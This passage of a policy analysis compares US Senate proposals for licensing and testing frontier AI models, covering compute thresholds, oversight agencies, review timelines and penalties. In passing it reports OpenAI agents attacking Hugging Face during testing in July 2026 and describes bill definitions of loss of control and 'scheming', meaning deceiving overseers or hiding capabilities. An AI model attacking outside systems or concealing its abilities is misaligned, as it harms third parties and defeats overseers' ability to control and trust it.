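They also did not cover changes to a model after approval. Developers keep adding training and tools, and each addition can create new abilities. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. Heim and Koessler suggest testing improved versions periodically, since testing every minor version would be impractical. Either rule would have worked with the Romney group's license. Without such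 a rule, a developer could get approval for a modest model and then make it much more capable.

### Who would grant the license?

The Romney group offered four candidates for the oversight entity:

- **An interagency body**, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which several departments jointly review foreign investments for threats to national security. It would draw on expertise from across the government.
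- **The Department of Commerce**, which contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a developer of measurements and technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licenses.
- **The Department of Energy**, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets.
- **A new agency**, on the grounds that the risks of frontier models "do not fit neatly" within any existing agency's responsibilities.

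Commerce was the easiest choice because it already had one office for technical standards and another for licensing. The Energy Department had more expertise in weapons, but Rick Stevens of its Argonne laboratory had told the Senate that the department should build advanced AI itself, so it might have both developed and regulated the technology. An interagency body would have included every relevant specialty, but disagreements between departments might have slowed its decisions. The group eventually chose Commerce for its bill, according to Senator Hassan's office.

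The Romney group wanted whichever body Congress chose to combine skilled AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, some on loan from other agencies. Many of the AI experts would presumably have come from the companies they were to regulate, and might have hoped to return. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for their body's staff to address this problem, which the Romney group did not mention.

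Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted their licensing body to be independent, though they did not explain how. The president can fire the heads of Commerce and Energy, so a White House would find it easier to influence licensing decisions made by either department. That might have mattered a great deal for a decision worth billions of dollars to one company.

### Which models would have been covered?

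The two frameworks would have treated GPT-4 differently. Blumenthal and Hawley named it as an example of a model whose developer should register. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train it. The Romney group's threshold was nearly five times higher, so OpenAI could have released GPT-4 without a license under that framework.

The gap was deliberate, because the Romney group wanted to regulate only models "still yet to be developed", as Senator Reed's office put it. The first model in Epoch's data to cross the threshold was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, ten months after the framework. At an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, it was well over the threshold, and xAI would have needed a license to release it.

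By mid-2025, Epoch AI had published estimates for 15 other models that matched or exceeded GPT-4's training compute, one of them still in training. Only two, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gave a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may have been below the threshold. If "sophisticated" meant at least as much training compute as GPT-4, Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have covered about eight times as many general-purpose models as the Romney group's, plus an unknown number of smaller models in high-risk uses.

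Epoch AI's public figures for 2026 add little to that count. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Developers often do not publish enough information for an estimate, so the true number of models above the line is probably much higher than the three in Epoch's figures. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

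This uncertainty would matter less to a regulator than to outsiders, since developers would have to report their training runs. The growing number of models would be a bigger problem, because a licensing requirement that applied to nobody in 2024 could require dozens of evaluations a year by the end of the decade. Epoch's projection may understate the work, because it counts each training run once, even if the developer releases several versions of the model.

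### The gap for specialized models

The Romney group's definition also covers models "intended to be used for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity, or nuclear development", apparently to catch specialized tools that a rule for general-purpose models would miss. These models are covered only if they also exceed 10^26 operations. That makes the clause almost useless for biology because, as Heim and Koessler note, biological AI tools generally need about 100 times less computing than general-purpose models.

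Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one. By July 2024, researchers estimated that one model had exceeded it. The senators adopted the order's general threshold but not the biological one, although biological weapons came first on their list of extreme risks.

Specialized tools can be dangerous even with very little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. Someone would still have had to make the molecules, but a license requirement that begins at 10^26 operations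 would not cover such a program.

There is a case for leaving these tools out. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit biological tools, because data quality matters more and many laboratories could afford enough compute to exceed a low threshold. If the senators agreed, they should have dropped the four-fields clause or regulated dangerous tools by what they do. As written, the clause implies protection that the framework would rarely provide.

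### How long would 10^26 have worked?

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. MIRI told the senators that the amount required for a given capability halves about every eight months, citing a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. On that trend, if a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after t months it takes

10^26 × (1/2)^(t/8).

After two years, the computing requirement has halved three times, to an eighth of the original, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Without giving notice or getting a license, a developer could then release a model as capable as those the senators worried about in 2024. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports a slightly slower halving, every nine months, which would still cut the requirement to about a sixth of the original.

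Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices, and report that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of the same capability to about $4.5 million in two years, which many start-ups could afford.

Meanwhile, the largest companies use these savings to train bigger models. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed licensing threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while it misses small models with abilities that once took enough compute to require a license. MIRI wanted the threshold to come down over time, but a regulator with 200 applications would want to raise it.

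### The arguments for and against a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler make the main case for thresholds. More training compute generally reduces a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each link is imperfect, so they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But it is practical, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and a high threshold largely spares small companies and university researchers. A threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model.

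They conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, and that tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions the developer must take. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes paperwork from restrictions. A company wrongly required to register fills in some unnecessary forms, but wrongly stopping a product does much more harm, so the government needs better evidence before doing so.

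The Romney group's design mostly passes this test. Developers whose models exceeded a computing power threshold would have to notify the government and undergo evaluation, and the results would determine how widely they could release the model. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold could still get a license for open release, but would have to wait for it.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes the main case against this kind of compute threshold. She argues that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and that no government adopting one had justified its number. The Romney group did not justify 10^26 either, beyond pointing to Biden's order. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*), which builds language models and so had an interest in the rules, but her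 evidence is public.

Much of that evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Hooker's examples also compare newer models with older ones, which mainly confirms the efficiency gains that Heim and Koessler already accept. Grok 4 is a better, later example. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

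Hooker's objection about inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question, has held up better. A model can work on a problem for longer or try many answers and keep the best, and none of this computing counts toward its training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match models above it this way. Extra computing stops helping at some point, though, unless engineers find better ways to use it. Counting inference toward the threshold would also be awkward, because the same model would then need a license for some uses and not others.

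She also complains that governments have not specified which operations count, an omission that would have been a particular problem for the Romney group's framework. In a technique called distillation, a company trains a very large model and uses its answers to train a smaller one. Fenwick describes how the smaller "student" might be nearly as capable as its "teacher" while staying below a legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation among the ways around compute rules. Under the Romney group's framework, the company would have had to give notice of the teacher and protect it, but could have avoided a license by keeping it private and releasing only the student. To prevent this, the senators would have had to count the teacher's operations toward the student's total or require a license for the student based on its abilities.

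Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentage would keep the regulator's workload manageable. It would also make the rule harder to follow, because a developer about to start training cannot know what its competitors will release that year. And if every leading model became dangerous at the same time, a percentage would still exempt some of them.

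A threshold that officials revise regularly would be simpler, and the Romney group wanted regular reevaluation. But the senators did not say who could change the threshold. Biden's order had given that job to the secretary of commerce, and MIRI urged the senators to let the regulator update the threshold quickly. If Congress kept the power, each revision would need a new law. By MIRI's figures, the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every eight months, and passing a law could easily take longer than that.

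## What changed when the senators turned the frameworks into bills?

Neither bill requires a license. Romney's group introduced S. 5616 in December 2024, replacing the license with a review that officials could choose whether to open. S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in government testing before release. Licensing would come later if Congress accepted a plan from the Energy Department.

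Both bills set the threshold for covering a model at 10^26 operations. The Romney group took this number from its framework, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal had not set a threshold in 2023. Under both bills, only Congress can change the threshold. Under S. 5616, the secretary of commerce would have recommended changes at least every two years. Under S. 2938, the secretary of energy could write a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Neither bill allows the quick updates that MIRI had asked for.

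### The Romney bill's safety office

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have given the Department of Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. An under secretary, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have run it. The under secretary would have needed experience in national security, but not necessarily in AI.

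The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on recruitment, pay and dismissal, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. Eight other agencies and bureaus, from the National Security Agency to the Department of Health and Human Services, would each have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. This design combines two of the framework's four options, a Commerce office and an interagency body. The senators required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but not in chemistry, although chemical weapons are one of the five risks in the bill. The under secretary could have added chemistry.

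The bill authorizes $50 million for all this, but an authorization only permits Congress to provide the money. The office would have received none of it until Congress passed a separate spending law.

### Foreign customers and large data centers

In their framework, the senators wanted sellers to report large purchases of computing power and to vet their customers, "particularly" foreign ones. The bill narrowed this to foreign customers. It would have required cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to record each foreign customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and where the customer would use the product. It would also have required them to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

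The definition of a foreign customer left a way around these rules. Any company organized under American law counted as a "United States person", whoever owned it. A Chinese AI developer could have set up a Delaware subsidiary and rented computing power through it, and the bill would not have required the cloud provider to ask who owned the subsidiary.

In another respect the rules are broader than the framework. The framework dealt only with large amounts of computing, but the bill sets no minimum for cloud services, so a small firm renting out virtual servers would have had to vet a Canadian customer who wanted to host a website. The under secretary might have written lighter standards for such firms, but the bill does not exempt them.

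Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 leading AI chips from 2023, would have had to report each site's location and owner, but not who used the machines or what those customers trained.

### The "take-home test"

Within a year of the bill becoming law, the under secretary would have designed an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. Senator Hassan's office called it a "take-home test", which recalled MIRI's earlier warning about companies "grading their own homework". The under secretary, rather than the developers, would have scored the submitted results against a standard rubric, but the scores would still have depended on how hard each developer tried to find dangerous abilities. The under secretary could also have demanded "additional materials", which might or might not have included access to the model for the government's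 own tests.

The best idea in the bill is "baseline risk", which the senators defined as how well a person could mount a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon without help from a covered model. The evaluation would have measured any increase over that baseline, or uplift, which most of the studies behind the senators' 2024 letter had failed to measure. By that standard, the models in RAND's experiment would have shown no increase in risk.

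The bill does not specify whether the baseline "person" is a novice or an expert, so the under secretary would still have had to decide. The choice matters because a model might help a novice a great deal and a trained virologist hardly at all, or the reverse.

The baseline also includes any help that person could get from models trained below the threshold, since it excludes only covered models. Suppose a person scores 3.5 on RAND's nine-point scale with the internet, 5 with a free model below the threshold and 5.5 with a new model above it. The new model raises the score by 2 points over the internet but by only 0.5 over the bill's baseline. A good argument for counting this way is that blocking the new model would do little to stop someone who already has the free one. But as small models improve, the baseline rises, and covered models can become steadily more dangerous without ever showing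 a large increase over it. A developer still could not have defended a model by arguing that a competitor's covered model was equally dangerous, because covered models would not have counted toward the baseline.

### A model's path through S. 5616

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it in the United States.

1. The company runs the government's evaluation on the model.
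2. It sends the under secretary written notice that it wants to deploy the model, together with the results.
3. The under secretary decides whether to open a review. If there is one, the office must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. Reviewers score the results, check that the company has followed the other rules, and decide whether it has sufficiently reduced the five risks.
5. Within five days of finishing, the under secretary tells the company the outcome. If the remaining risk to national security is too high, the under secretary may prohibit deployment and must explain why.
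6. The company can submit new material and get another review within 90 days. It can also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

A company that lost, asked for another review, lost again and then appealed could have spent 280 days in the process (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90), plus the time it needed to prepare its requests. The first 90 days would have started when the office accepted the notice, not when it arrived, so officials could have gained time by rejecting an incomplete notice.

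The appeal would have gone to the under secretary's boss, who might have been reluctant to overrule a subordinate, or might have overruled one for political reasons. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators negotiating a different bill in September 2026 considered a similar power to block models, but would have let companies challenge a decision in federal court. S. 5616 does not mention court challenges, although general administrative law usually allows companies to sue over an agency's final decision.

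One definition in S. 5616 would have needed fixing for the bill to work smoothly, because it covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that phrase would exclude a new model until Americans could use it, when the review should already have taken place. A court would probably have read the phrase to mean models intended for American users, because otherwise the review would have had almost nothing to examine.

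### Would the company have had to wait?

S. 5616 bans deploying a model only after the under secretary has prohibited its deployment. No clause requires a company to hold the model back during a review or to wait between giving notice and releasing it, so on the text alone, a company could give notice and release the model on the same day.

If the model ran on the company's own servers, the office could still have ordered the company to cut off access, because "deploy" in the bill includes providing access. If the company had published the weights, a prohibition three months later would have been almost useless.

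The secretary of commerce could have closed this gap with a regulation requiring notice 90 days before release, because Section 8 of the bill lets the secretary set timelines for developers' duties. A court might also have inferred a waiting period from the heading "Pre-Deployment Review", though courts are usually reluctant to add duties that Congress left out. The senators compared the process to the government's review of foreign investments and promised a "90-day window", so they surely expected developers to wait, but they did not write that requirement into the bill.

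Senator Hassan's office also promised a "presumption of approval", a phrase that appears nowhere in the bill. The phrase fairly describes the procedure, because a company can release its model unless the under secretary acts. But once a review begins, the bill does not require the under secretary to favor approval or the government to prove that a model is dangerous. The company must have "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, and the under secretary decides what is sufficient.

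The press release also makes the bill sound gentler than it is. It says the bill would "help" developers identify good practices for red-teaming, but the bill makes the government's red-teaming standards compulsory. The release mentions penalties without saying that they include prison.

### Fines and prison

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. If someone broke any other rule in the bill, the under secretary would have had to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could have asked a federal court for an order enforcing the law.

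Oddly, a company that released a dangerous model without telling anyone would not have risked prison under the bill, because the under secretary could prohibit a model only after a review and could open a first review only after receiving the company's notice. A company that gave notice and then released the model despite a prohibition would have risked it. The daily fine would have added up to at most $365 million a year, which is less than 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. A court order to withdraw the model would have been the more serious threat, unless the company had already published the weights.

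### What the Romney group gave up

If the government did nothing, a model would have stayed off the market under the framework's license but could have gone on sale under S. 5616. The difference would have mattered most when the office was short of staff. If companies submitted 60 models a year and the office spent the full 90 days on each, it would have had about 15 reviews open at once. A licensing office that couldn't keep up would have left frustrated companies waiting. Because S. 5616 made reviews optional, the office could have cleared its backlog by letting models through unexamined.

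The difference between requiring a license and allowing a review would also have mattered under an administration that disliked regulation. Such an administration could approve every license application, but officials would have to sign the approvals. Because S. 5616 lets the under secretary open a review without requiring one, the office could have reviewed no models and still complied with the law. Congress would at least have learned this from the office's annual report, which had to include the number of reviews and their outcomes.

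The bill dropped the framework's tiers along with its license. The framework would have allowed some models only for vetted customers or limited public use, whereas the bill lets the under secretary prohibit deployment but gives the office no explicit power to attach conditions. Officials and a company might still have agreed informally on a restricted release. The bill also leaves unclear whether a company that first offers a model through a chatbot needs a new evaluation and notice to publish its weights later. Publishing them is arguably a new deployment, but the company could argue that the model had already been through the process.

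The senators also dropped the framework's requirement that developers notify the government before training (AGORA has the framework's full text). Developers would still have had to follow the red-teaming standards during training and report that they had done so. The secretary of commerce could perhaps have set an early deadline for those reports and learned about training runs that way. Without such a deadline, the government might first have heard of a model when the company was ready to sell it.

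The bill goes further than the framework in its definition of a developer, which includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. This partly addresses the problem of companies changing a model after approval. Unfortunately, the definition also covers a start-up that downloads an open model and adapts it for law firms. The start-up would have had to evaluate the model for weapons risks and give notice before selling it, although the senators wrote in the same bill that new rules should not "bar new entrants".

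The sponsors did not publicly explain why they dropped the license. In Senator Hassan's announcement, Moran mentioned feedback from the technology industry, government and others, and Romney said he hoped the bill would be a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration". The promise to prevent "unnecessary roadblocks to deployment" suggests that the sponsors wanted a proposal that industry and the new Trump administration could tolerate.

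Even if the bill had become law on the day the senators introduced it, the government would have had until December 2025 to finish the evaluation and regulations. xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the threshold, ten months before that deadline.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Department of Energy 90 days to create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. GPT-4, which the senators gave in 2023 as an example of a model to regulate, would fall well below that threshold.

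Under S. 2938, developers would have to take part in the program and give the secretary of energy the information and materials needed to run it. They could not release a system until they complied. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. In S. 5616, $1 million is the maximum, so a fine could be much smaller. The minimum in S. 2938 would have little effect on the largest companies but could ruin a small one that "substantially modifies" a covered model and fails to meet a requirement.

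Under this bill, the government would do much more of the testing than under S. 5616. Officials would run classified tests and attack models with methods at least as good as the "jailbreaks" people use to get around a model's safeguards. Where feasible, independent organizations would make their own assessments. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found in testing. The bill does not authorize any money for this, so the department would have to use its existing budget or ask Congress for more.

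### Approval or disclosure?

Several readers thought a model would have to pass these tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a ban on releasing a model until it meets "safety criteria", and fines for operating without "government clearance". The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) also describes "testing and approval before deployment".

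MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the requirement as disclosure before deployment, which is closer to the bill's text. The bill sets no pass mark and lets nobody reject a model for being unsafe. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model would help terrorists, and still release the model the next day. Senator Hawley's office also presented the duty as submitting information before release in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

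But the department might be able to delay a model for a long time. S. 2938 does not define what it means to "participate in the program", and it sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no process for appeal. If the secretary decided that a developer had to complete every test before release, a slow testing program could keep a safe model off the market. S. 2938 does not let the government block a model for being dangerous. S. 5616 would have, but it gave officials 90 days to decide.

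The ban's start date is another problem, because the ban would apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before there was a program for developers to join.

### Loss of control enters the law

The Romney group largely ignored MIRI's request to cover models that escape human control. S. 5616's definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only where they relate to the same five weapons and cyber risks. Otherwise, the bill leaves new dangers to a study every two years.

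Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists loss of control first among its "adverse AI incidents". The others are a risk that an adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, significant harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding what the model can do. An attempt at any of these also counts. The bill does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although testing for weaponization would presumably include them.

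The definition of loss of control is far too broad because it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", even if the behavior causes no harm. A chatbot that writes 200 words after a user asks for 100 might qualify if the user counts as its operator. The program is supposed to estimate how likely each model is to cause an adverse incident, and under this definition an accurate estimate for every current model would be close to 100 percent. Officials would have to separate trivial deviations from instructions from dangerous behavior themselves.

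The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would count under any sensible definition. Two months later, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The incident supports their case for government testing, but it happened during OpenAI's own tests, and the bill's ban applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access to a model.

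MIRI noticed this gap in 2025 and wanted developers to disclose information before training begins and before they use a model internally. The bill partly addresses this, since its definition of a developer includes a company "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the secretary could ask such a company for information. But the secretary would first have to know about the training run, and no clause requires the company to disclose it.

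### A plan for permanent oversight

S. 2938 is largely a bill for gathering evidence. Within 360 days, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Licensing returns in this plan, which "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. This wording is stronger than MIRI's description of licensing as something the recommendation "can include". The secretary would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and to keep the rules effective as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. None of this would bind developers until Congress passed another law.

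If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have only 270 days to test models, analyze the results and design a permanent system. The senators were still asking for a vote in September 2026, when the first plan would have been due if the bill had become law when they introduced it.

The program would also have to prepare for artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works on its own for long periods and could change itself in ways that escape human control. If such a system seemed likely, officials would have to develop options for the government, "including potential nationalization". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this perhaps the most controversial clause. Officials would only have to describe the option, however, and the bill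 does not authorize the government to take over a company.

### What survived from the 2023 framework

In their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal kept pre-deployment testing, outside evaluation and their interest in jobs, but dropped most of the rest of their framework. They replaced the independent oversight body with a program under a cabinet secretary and removed the conflict-of-interest rules for staff. The bill does not cover smaller models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It also leaves out export controls, the limits on Section 230, watermarks, protections for children and the right to human review.

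The 2023 framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office included a plan for a public database of incidents. The bill replaced this with classified testing. Blumenthal said the new program would provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI. The bill requires reports to developers and Congress but does not require the department to publish any of them.

The senators moved some of the missing ideas into other bills. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that use their personal data or creative work without consent (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*). The day after introducing S. 2938, Hawley joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill that would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over harm from a defective one (Senator Hawley's office,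 *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). In October 2026, he and another Democrat, Chris Murphy, proposed making developers liable for hacking by AI agents if the developers knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions. That bill would also let state attorneys general sue (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*), reviving another part of the 2023 framework.

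Splitting the framework this way lets Hawley find a different Democratic partner for each subject, and a dispute over lawsuits need not block the testing program. But S. 2938 alone gives a developer little legal reason to act on a bad test result. The 2023 framework combined testing with licenses the government could refuse and a right for victims to sue.

### The four documents compared

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Romney group's framework (2024) | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
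|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models; models in high-risk uses | Above 10^26 operations and either general-purpose or for four sensitive fields | Above 10^26 operations and either general-purpose or for similar fields | Above 10^26 operations |
| Before training | Not stated | Notice to the government | No notice | No notice, but the secretary may request information |
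| Before release | Company license; timing not stated | Model license, in tiers | Developer's own evaluation, notice and an optional review | Participation in government testing |
| Power to block an unsafe model | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overseer | New independent body | Four options | Department of Commerce | Department of Energy |
| Penalties | Lawsuits; no fines named | None named | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day |

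## Was licensing a sound way to regulate frontier AI?

The senators dropped licensing from their bills. A licensing rule keeps a product off the market until an official approves it. Supporters thought frontier models could be dangerous enough to justify the wait. Opponents thought licensing would protect large companies, end open-weight releases, or leave officials with decisions they couldn't make well.

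### The case for making developers wait

Drug regulation shows how delaying approval can prevent harm. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly asked for more safety data, and in the meantime doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. The FDA could withhold approval by finding the company's evidence inadequate, without having to prove that thalidomide was dangerous.

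The case for waiting for approval before release is stronger for an open-weight model than for a drug, because published weights, unlike pills, can't be recalled. For a model on a company's own servers, the case depends on the harm. At the September 2023 hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Hawley brought up Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged a New York Times reporter to break up his marriage. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time and that the company fixed the problem by the next day, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. A government can reasonably let a company correct faults like that after release. The case for waiting is stronger when shutting down the model wouldn't stop the harm, as when a chatbot has helped someone release a virus.

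Licensing also gets information from developers, who know far more about their models than officials do. Biden's executive order sought this information by requiring reports, which didn't delay any developer. But a company has a much stronger reason to answer an official's questions fully if it can't sell its model until it does than if it risks only a penalty for a poor report.

Some prominent Senate witnesses argued for licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on how government approval of frontier models could work, quotes Altman supporting risk assessments before release as part of a licensing system like those in other dangerous industries. It also quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who wanted a licensing regime with "certain guarantees of security" before deployment. Yet the paper found that nobody had published a detailed design for such a system and assessed whether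 it would work, even though senators were already proposing licenses.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) was more cautious. It supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate, and warned that licensing could be excessive for the systems of 2023. This counts against Blumenthal and Hawley, who wanted the developer of GPT-4 to register, and supports the Romney group's decision to start with models more powerful than any then in use.

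Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that a license for release would be enough, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before the developer applied. They suggested a second license for development. The Romney group chose a weaker version, which required notice and security standards during development but did not require developers to get permission.

### What the witnesses said

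Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on September 12, 2023, four days after they announced their framework. Blumenthal told the three witnesses that the senators had "no pride of authorship" and wanted comments. All three accepted some kind of licensing, but they disagreed about what to license.

Smith (2023) was the most enthusiastic. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, he argued that most AI models do narrow tasks such as translation and need no new law, but that frontier models are too unpredictable for companies to regulate themselves. He suggested that developers might have to notify the government of large training runs and test their models extensively before release. He also wanted to license the data centers that run the most capable models, which the framework did not propose.

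Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Smith whether a license would permit training a model, selling it or using it. Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared it to aviation, where Boeing must get a new plane certified before an airline can fly it. Under that approach, each model would need its own license. The framework Smith was praising would have licensed companies, so his answer was closer to what the Romney group proposed seven months later.

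William Dally, chief scientist at the chip designer Nvidia, preferred regulating AI by how it is used. He said a model that chooses medical procedures carries a high risk, while one that controls a building's temperature does not. He called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality", and argued that people could stay in control by keeping a human between a model's output and anything it could seriously damage. That works only as long as companies keep the human there, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could act on outside computers by themselves.

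Licensing by use makes sense for a hospital, which operates openly and can apply for a license. It does little to address the Romney group's main fear, because a terrorist planning an attack with a general-purpose chatbot won't apply for one.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, supported licensing but wanted much more. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) described a license as a way to make companies prove themselves worthy of trust "as a prerequisite to market entry". But he warned that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into a "box-checking exercise". He therefore asked for legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people AI systems affect, and for bans on some practices.

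His warning fits Blumenthal and Hawley's license well, because a company could have met its conditions just by maintaining four programs. He also thought face surveillance might never be safe to deploy, but the framework would have let a company build facial recognition if it met the licensing requirements.

### Large companies and small ones

Getting a license takes money and time whatever the applicant's size, so a licensing requirement is hardest on small companies. Even Smith said a license shouldn't be so difficult to get that only "a small number of big companies" could manage it. Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs with good ideas to be able to release models "without huge barriers".

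Smith's proposal shows why people worry about large companies designing these rules. If developers of the most capable models had to use licensed data centers, many would have to rent space from a large cloud company, and Microsoft is one of the largest. His security argument could still be right, but Congress should have asked someone else to check it. Neither framework called for licensed data centers.

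The objection is much more serious for Blumenthal and Hawley's framework than for the Romney group's. Suppose an application costs $2 million in testing, lawyers and paperwork. That would add less than 3 percent to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $70 million, but it would be twice the cost of facial recognition software that a start-up built for $1 million. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have covered that start-up, because its license requirement also applied to models used in high-risk situations.

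The Romney group's license might even have helped small developers, who could have released their models at once while the largest companies waited for approval. A well-funded start-up above the threshold would have been worse off than a company like Microsoft, which has income from other products, because a company with only one product may run out of money while officials review its model. A deadline for decisions would have reduced this problem. Neither framework had one, but the Romney group later put a 90-day limit in its bill.

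### Open-weight models

Smith supported licensing but told the senators to consider its effect on open-source models. Once other people have copies of a model's weights, its developer can't watch for misuse, report incidents or block a customer. A license that requires continuing control over a model therefore prohibits open-weight release, even if the law doesn't mention it.

Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing conditions included a program for reporting harmful incidents, but did not specify whether a developer could satisfy this condition by passing on the reports it happened to receive. They also wrote their rules for companies, and the framework does not specify whether a university laboratory or a group of volunteers that publishes a capable model would need a license.

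The Romney group handled open models better. Its license had a tier for open release, and its threshold would have exempted almost every open model of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Meta, well under half the threshold. The license would have mattered for later and larger models. If officials had concluded that a model could help people make biological weapons once someone removed its safeguards, they should have refused the open tier, and the developer could still have offered the model through its own servers. Supporters of open models would lose something, but it's hard to see what else a rule against extreme risks could do.

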